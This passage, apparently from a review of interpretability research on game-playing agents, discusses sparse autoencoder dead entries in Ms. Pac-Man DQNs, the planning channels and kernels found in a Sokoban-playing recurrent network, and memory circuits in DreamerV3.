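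The enemies' movements depend entirely on the player's past moves, so a network could memorize one successful sequence. To prevent this, DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous move 25 percent of the time, whatever the network chose. Training also included random moves, whose share fell from 15 to 3.75 percent. The trained networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

Each network then played another 20,000 games without the random moves, and DuPlessie trained one TopK autoencoder per network on its second-to-last layer. Each dictionary had 2,048 entries, four times the number of units in the layer, and 50 of them were active on each input. DuPlessie counted an entry as dead if it stayed inactive throughout 2,500 games. This also counts a few extremely rare entries as dead, but they would be hard to interpret anyway.

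Between 70 and 85 percent of the dictionary entries were dead, compared with the 10 to 50 percent that Barez and colleagues report for poorly tuned autoencoders for language models. Seventeen of the 24 dictionaries had fewer live entries than the layer's 512 units, although a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find more features than there are units.

So many dead entries also make the live ones less sparse. Since 50 entries must be active on every input, a live entry is active on $50/L$ of the inputs on average, where $L$ is the number of live entries.

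| Dead entries | Live entries | Average share of inputs on which a live entry is active |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 614 | 8.1% |
| 75% | 512 | 9.8% |
| 85% | 307 | 16.3% |

DuPlessie considers an entry unlikely to be interpretable if it is active on more than roughly 10 percent of inputs or fewer than 0.1 percent. In most of the dictionaries, live entries have an average activation rate near or above the upper limit. But a few entries that are almost always active can raise an average considerably, and DuPlessie shows that a large share of live entries in one dictionary fall between the two limits.

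### What the live entries respond to

DuPlessie judged entries by looking at the frames that activated them most and at how removing the entries changed the Q-values. Most entries with a suitable frequency seemed interpretable, but a large minority did not. The paper gives no count and describes two entries in detail.

Entry 748 is active on 8 percent of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up. It lowers the values of moving down or right and raises the values of several moves up or left. This makes sense because the player has already collected many of the points on the right.

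Entry 63 is active on 0.56 percent of frames, which fall into two groups. In the more common group, it favours moving up and to the right, toward another power-up. In the other, it favours moving right and slightly discourages moving up, which may help the player catch a ghost. DuPlessie regards this as a failure to separate two concepts and finds it puzzling, because the autoencoder had plenty of unused entries for the second one.

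The value objective may explain this. The two situations look different to a person, but moving right has a higher value in both. A layer that prepares Q-values could represent this shared consequence as one feature, and a single autoencoder entry for it would then be correct. Labels based on the screen would still make that entry look like a mixture.

The reported effects do not quite fit this explanation either. If the layer feeds a linear output layer, removing an entry with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ changes the Q-value of each action $a$ by $-z_i\,w_a^\top d_i$. The effects across the nine actions should then have the same pattern on every frame and differ only in strength. But entry 63 favours moving up in one group of frames and discourages it in the other. The paper does not explain the difference, which leaves some doubt about what the effects measure.

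DuPlessie also states that the autoencoders model the layer extremely well, but reports no reconstruction error and does not test how a network plays with reconstructed activations. The study also does not compare the dictionary entries with single units, and a dictionary is only worth the effort if its entries are easier to interpret than the units. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that, in a recurrent network trained on that puzzle game, single channels matched the agent's planned moves better than autoencoder entries did.

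### Live entries and score

The result in the title concerns the relation between live entries and the network's score. One might expect better players to have more features. Instead, the weakest networks tended to have either the fewest or the most live entries, and the best ones were in between. DuPlessie fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 L^2$$

which explained 33 percent of the variation in scores, or 27 percent after a correction for the number of fitted terms. The $p$-value was 0.0146. If the number of live entries had no relation to the score, a fit this good would occur by chance about once in 70 studies.

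This test compares the curve with a flat line, not with a sloping straight line, so the $p$-value is no evidence that an intermediate number of entries is best. The curve also seems to have been chosen in response to the data, since DuPlessie describes a steady increase as the natural expectation. Choosing a curve's shape after seeing the points makes a small $p$-value easier to get. The word "predict" in the title refers to a fit on the same 24 networks, which was not tested on any others.

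The number of live entries may also depend on the games as much as on the network. Each autoencoder learned from games that its own DQN played. A network that loses quickly rarely gets past the start of the game, and one that gets stuck in a corner produces many near-identical frames. Both could change that number even if the hidden layers were equally rich. Running all 24 networks on the same frames would remove this difference.

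A second autoencoder trained on the same network might also have a different number of live entries. Paulo and Belrose found that changing the random seed alone changes many of the features an autoencoder learns. DuPlessie trained one autoencoder per network, so the study's results don't separate differences between networks from differences between autoencoder training runs.

### Why most entries were dead

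DuPlessie suggests that the dictionaries may have found as many features as the game requires, so further entries would be useless. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) provides some support for this idea. Norton counted how many units of a 64-unit layer were used by Atari agents trained with PPO, a method that trains the choice of action directly. When Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the rest, the agents used 1 to 11 units for Pong, 17 to 26 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders. Removing the active units in Pong reduced play to chance level.

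The number of active units thus rose with the complexity of the game, but only in networks with frozen layers. When Norton trained all the layers, as DuPlessie did, agents used 49 to 64 of the 64 units whatever the game. However, active units are a poor measure of how many things a layer represents. Norton also computed the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

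where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the ratio is $m$. In fully trained Breakout agents, 51 units were active in one layer, but the ratio in the next was only about 3.6. A trained network can therefore use nearly all its units and still vary mainly along a few dimensions. If DuPlessie's networks do the same, a few hundred live entries would be plenty.

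Dead units in the DQN itself could have a similar effect. *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that many units in the second hidden layer of DQN-type agents were zero on every input in two simple tasks. If 200 of DuPlessie's 512 units were dead, only 312 dimensions would be left to describe, and 400 live entries would exceed that number. The study does not report how many units were active.

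Another possible cause is that the data is not varied enough for a sparse autoencoder to separate many features, because consecutive frames of Ms. Pac-Man differ very little. DuPlessie, however, chose the game because there are many things to track and few of them matter at any moment. Both can be true, since the objects on the screen may combine in many ways while the values the network computes from them vary much less.

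Weak play could also contribute to the dead entries. Wang's group reports that early results on DQN representations were inconsistent until the agents had been trained properly. DuPlessie's networks often made avoidable mistakes, such as running into enemies. But the best of them scored 2,411, close to the 2,251 that Annasamy and Sycara measured for an improved version of DQN after 10 million frames. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. The share of dead entries was high in both good and bad networks, so weak play cannot be the main cause.

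The training of the autoencoders is a more likely culprit. In a TopK autoencoder, an entry that is never among the 50 strongest contributes nothing to the reconstruction. The training signal therefore doesn't reach it, and it may stay dead for good. Common remedies are to restart dead entries with new weights or to add a second term to the loss,

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \|(x - \hat x) - \hat e\|^2$$

where $\hat e$ is an attempt by the dead entries to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. DuPlessie cites work that restarts dead entries but describes neither remedy in the study's own training.

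These remedies can be very effective. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used an auxiliary term of this kind and recorded at most 3 dead entries out of 16,384. The approach also works outside language. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied it to a weather-forecasting network, and the number of dead entries fell as training continued, though more slowly for large dictionaries with few active entries. In Young's autoencoder for the memory of a recurrent language model, however, 85 percent of entries were dead, so a share this high can occur without a game or a value objective.

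The training settings are therefore the best-supported explanation for the general level of dead entries. They can't explain why some dictionaries had twice as many live entries as others, because DuPlessie used the same settings for all 24. That difference must come from the networks, the games they played or the random seeds.

Training an autoencoder with the auxiliary loss on the same activations would help decide between the explanations. If the revived entries lowered the reconstruction error and responded to recognisable situations, the original dictionaries had missed features. If they added nothing, DuPlessie's idea of a true number would be more plausible, especially if dictionaries of 1,024 and 4,096 entries ended up with about the same number of useful entries. The experiment should also vary the number of active entries, since a layer whose activations vary mostly along a few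 dimensions might need far fewer than 50.

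## A Sokoban-playing recurrent network whose plans were located

DuPlessie's dictionaries revealed only a little about how a network chooses its moves in Ms. Pac-Man. For the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have traced a recurrent network's plans most of the way from the picture of the board to the next move, partly by reading the network's weights. This work is the strongest evidence against the view that networks other than transformers are hard to analyze.

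### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8-by-8 grid of squares inside the outer walls.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC(3,3), in 2019. It has three LSTM layers, with convolutions in place of the usual weight matrices. In each layer, the hidden state and the cell state each have 32 channels, and every channel has one value for each square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. A small MLP then turns the last layer's hidden state into a move. The network has 1.29 million weights.

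One of the network's outputs gives a probability for each of the four moves, and another estimates the future reward from the current position. Training adjusts the move probabilities directly, so this is not a deep Q-network, which would pick the move with the highest Q-value. Training is also model-free, meaning the network has no separate model for predicting how the board will change. The network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 per step. After 2 billion steps of training, it solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty ones.

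### Reading plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design and looked for two properties of each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They labeled the squares by letting the network play on and recording what happened.

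A linear probe given only the 32 cell-state values at a square predicted both properties far better than a probe given the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network keeps information about a square at that square. The predicted pushes formed paths from boxes to targets, and these paths seemed to grow from both ends. When the network had to stand still for five steps, its plans predicted its later actions better.

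To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on that route, and a direction vector where the long route began.

| Layer edited | Player took the long route | With random vectors | Box took the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
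| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are ordinary steering vectors, applied square by square, and they worked well. But the 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs, and the edits to the short route had to be repeated at every step.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, used difficult standard levels instead. Its probe predicted box directions accurately up to 50 moves ahead. Editing the network along the probe's vectors made a box go the intended way in 49 percent of cases. In 82.5 percent of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. For edits to the player's direction, the figures were 7 and 21 percent.

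The same study found that the network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early circles, which suggests that the circles mostly give the network more time to compute.

### Channels that hold future moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from FAR.AI, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they did not need the probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and found many that each represent a single direction. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means the player will push a box right from there.

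| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future steps of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The very next move | 8 |
| Positions, mainly of targets | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others the 10th to the 50th. This lets the network store two pushes in different directions on the same square. A long-term channel holds the later push until the player has made the earlier one.

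Some labels are better supported than others. Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple regression to predict each channel's values from the board and the future moves. The correlation was 0.66 for the box channels but only 0.48 for the channels with several directions, not much above the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. They consider these correlations lower bounds because the regression misses gradual changes and rejected plans.

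An LSTM's cell state can hold information that a closed output gate keeps out of the hidden state, but this was a minor problem in the Sokoban network. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by 21 percent. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

### How a plan grows

In a convolutional layer, a kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how each square's new value depends on the squares around it. Let $R(r, c)$ be the "box right" value in row $r$ and column $c$, and $D(r, c)$ the "box down" value. In simplified form, the kernels add these terms to $R(r, c)$:

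$$\underbrace{w\,R(r, c-1)}_{\text{forwards}} \; + \; \underbrace{w\,R(r, c+1)}_{\text{backwards}} \; + \; \underbrace{v\,D(r-1, c)}_{\text{turn}}$$

The forward term extends a plan because a box pushed right from column $c-1$ lands in column $c$. The backward term adds the push that would bring a box to the start of an existing path. The turn term joins a push down to a push right. Its weight $v$ is smaller than $w$, so plans tend to go straight. In the real network, these and many other terms feed the gates.

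Suppose a box is in the top left corner of an open area of three by three squares, with the target in the bottom right corner and enough floor around the area for the player. Two routes are equally short:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: down or right | right | down |
| Row 2 | down | | down |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

The first layers activate "down" and "right" on the box's square, "right" on the square to the left of the target, and "down" on the square above the target. The forward kernel then extends "down" from the box to row 2. The backward kernel extends "right" from the square beside the target to the bottom left corner, and the turn kernel adds to the same value. This joins the two ends of the left-hand route. The other route forms in the same way. A negative contribution at the target keeps the plan from extending past it.

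"Down" and "right" now compete on the box's square, because the kernels between short-term channels for different directions have negative weights. If "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.50, and each update multiplies each value by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other, the values become 0.575 and 0.475 after one update and 0.925 and 0.125 after four. In a similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues recorded, both routes were visible by the second tick, and the network had settled on a direction for the first push by the sixth. When they removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

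If there is a wall in the bottom left corner, the network gives the "down" channel a negative value there. The kernel that extends plans backwards carries this negative value up to row 2 and then to the box, where "down" weakens and "right" becomes the stronger of the two. The network thus uses the same weights to build plans and to undo a plan that fails.

To turn the plan into a move, the channels for the player copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Other channels pick out the step at the player's current position and spread it across the whole board, where the MLP reads it.

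The network usually chooses the route that connects first, so it prefers short routes without representing their length. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each missing its last two, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares, it chose the shorter one. The training reward penalises every step, so the network's preference differs slightly from its training goal. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The competing routes are good evidence that the network compares several plans, although it does so by activation strength rather than an explicit estimate of reward. FAR.AI's earlier study had tentatively concluded that the network does not compare plans in this way.

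### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing their memory at each step, setting their previous values to zero and recomputing them from the previous observation alone. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, and erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan, though the other channels also affect the solve rate.

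They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move. An edit counted as a success if it worked for at least one of the alternative moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the player | 20.7% |

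The top two scores were expected because these channels are the last stage before the MLP. The player channels did much better than the earlier probe, even though they only matter when the player isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For boxes, the margins of error overlap, so the channels' advantage over the probe may be due to chance.

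The backtracking test covered 512 levels and used moments when a planned square lost more than half its value after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative when routes compete, which may explain the lower figure. But changing the sign both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one, which the kernels would pass to the planned square. Setting the value to zero would have separated the two effects.

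The explanation also suggested a fix for the network's failure on boards much larger than those in training, where plans faded before their two ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that update the state by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level at 40 by 40 squares, when it had failed at 30 by 30. A small probe replaced the MLP, which accepts only the original board size. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a plan stuck in a loop at that value. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that plans fade than that the list of path channels is exactly right.

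Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. The finding is therefore more robust than many of the dictionary entries in earlier sections, which often do not reappear in a second run.

The network sometimes pushes one box, then another, then the first again to save steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

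### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a more general game-playing agent than the Sokoban network and, unlike that network, is model-based. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains that DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its choice of moves entirely on sequences that this model generates. The agent carries a recurrent state from step to step and combines it with a compact code for the current observation.

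*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) looked for the parts of the network that store and use memory by learning which weights to keep. It found circuits that performed the task fully with as little as 0.16 percent of the original parameters. Edits based on these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 percent of cases on average. *RolloutFaith* (2026) also points to the recurrent state. After an edit changed DreamerV3's predictions, restoring the recurrent state removed the later effect, but restoring the observation code left most of it in place.

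Finding a small circuit narrows down where to look, but it doesn't explain the computation the way the analysis of the Sokoban kernels does. Some of the circuit's performance may also come from choosing which weights to keep, since that choice can act as a form of training. Sobotka found that applying the circuits as masks improved networks that had not finished training.

### Why the analysis worked

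The Sokoban network's state has the same layout as the board, and the same kernels act on every square. A channel therefore has the same meaning at every square, and a researcher can view it as a picture and see a path. The 512-unit hidden layers of a typical DQN and the state of an ordinary LSTM have no such layout.

The researchers also knew what to look for, because a Sokoban plan is a set of directions on squares, and they could take the labels from the network's later moves. Known properties and labels may be enough for probes to work even when a network's state isn't laid out like a board. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed a transformer and a diffusion model that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from both, and nonlinear probes were only slightly better. Nobody has a comparable list of properties to probe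 for in a network that plans an essay or a conversation.

Single channels had clear meanings, probably because LSTM gates act on each channel separately. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore interpret the weights between channels. The network's first two layers have no gates or other nonlinear functions, so their channels were no more likely to be meaningful than any other directions. To interpret these layers, the researchers had to multiply their weights with those of the next layer. A transformer's residual stream presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because researchers would have to find the meaningful directions before they could study the weights that connect them.

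In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, single channels predicted the next move better than sparse autoencoder features did, by 5.9 percentage points on average. This is probably because each square has only 32 hidden values and most of them are already interpretable, which leaves the autoencoder little to separate.

Recurrence does not seem to be necessary for a readable plan. The same study probed a feedforward Sokoban-playing network with 3.07 million weights, and the probe predicted box directions about as well as in DRC(3,3). That network computed its plan from scratch before every move, but it was still convolutional, so it kept the layout of the board. Training an ordinary LSTM on the same levels would show how much the layout matters. If probes found its plans but no single unit held them, researchers could still steer the network but would find it much harder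 to read the planning algorithm from its weights.
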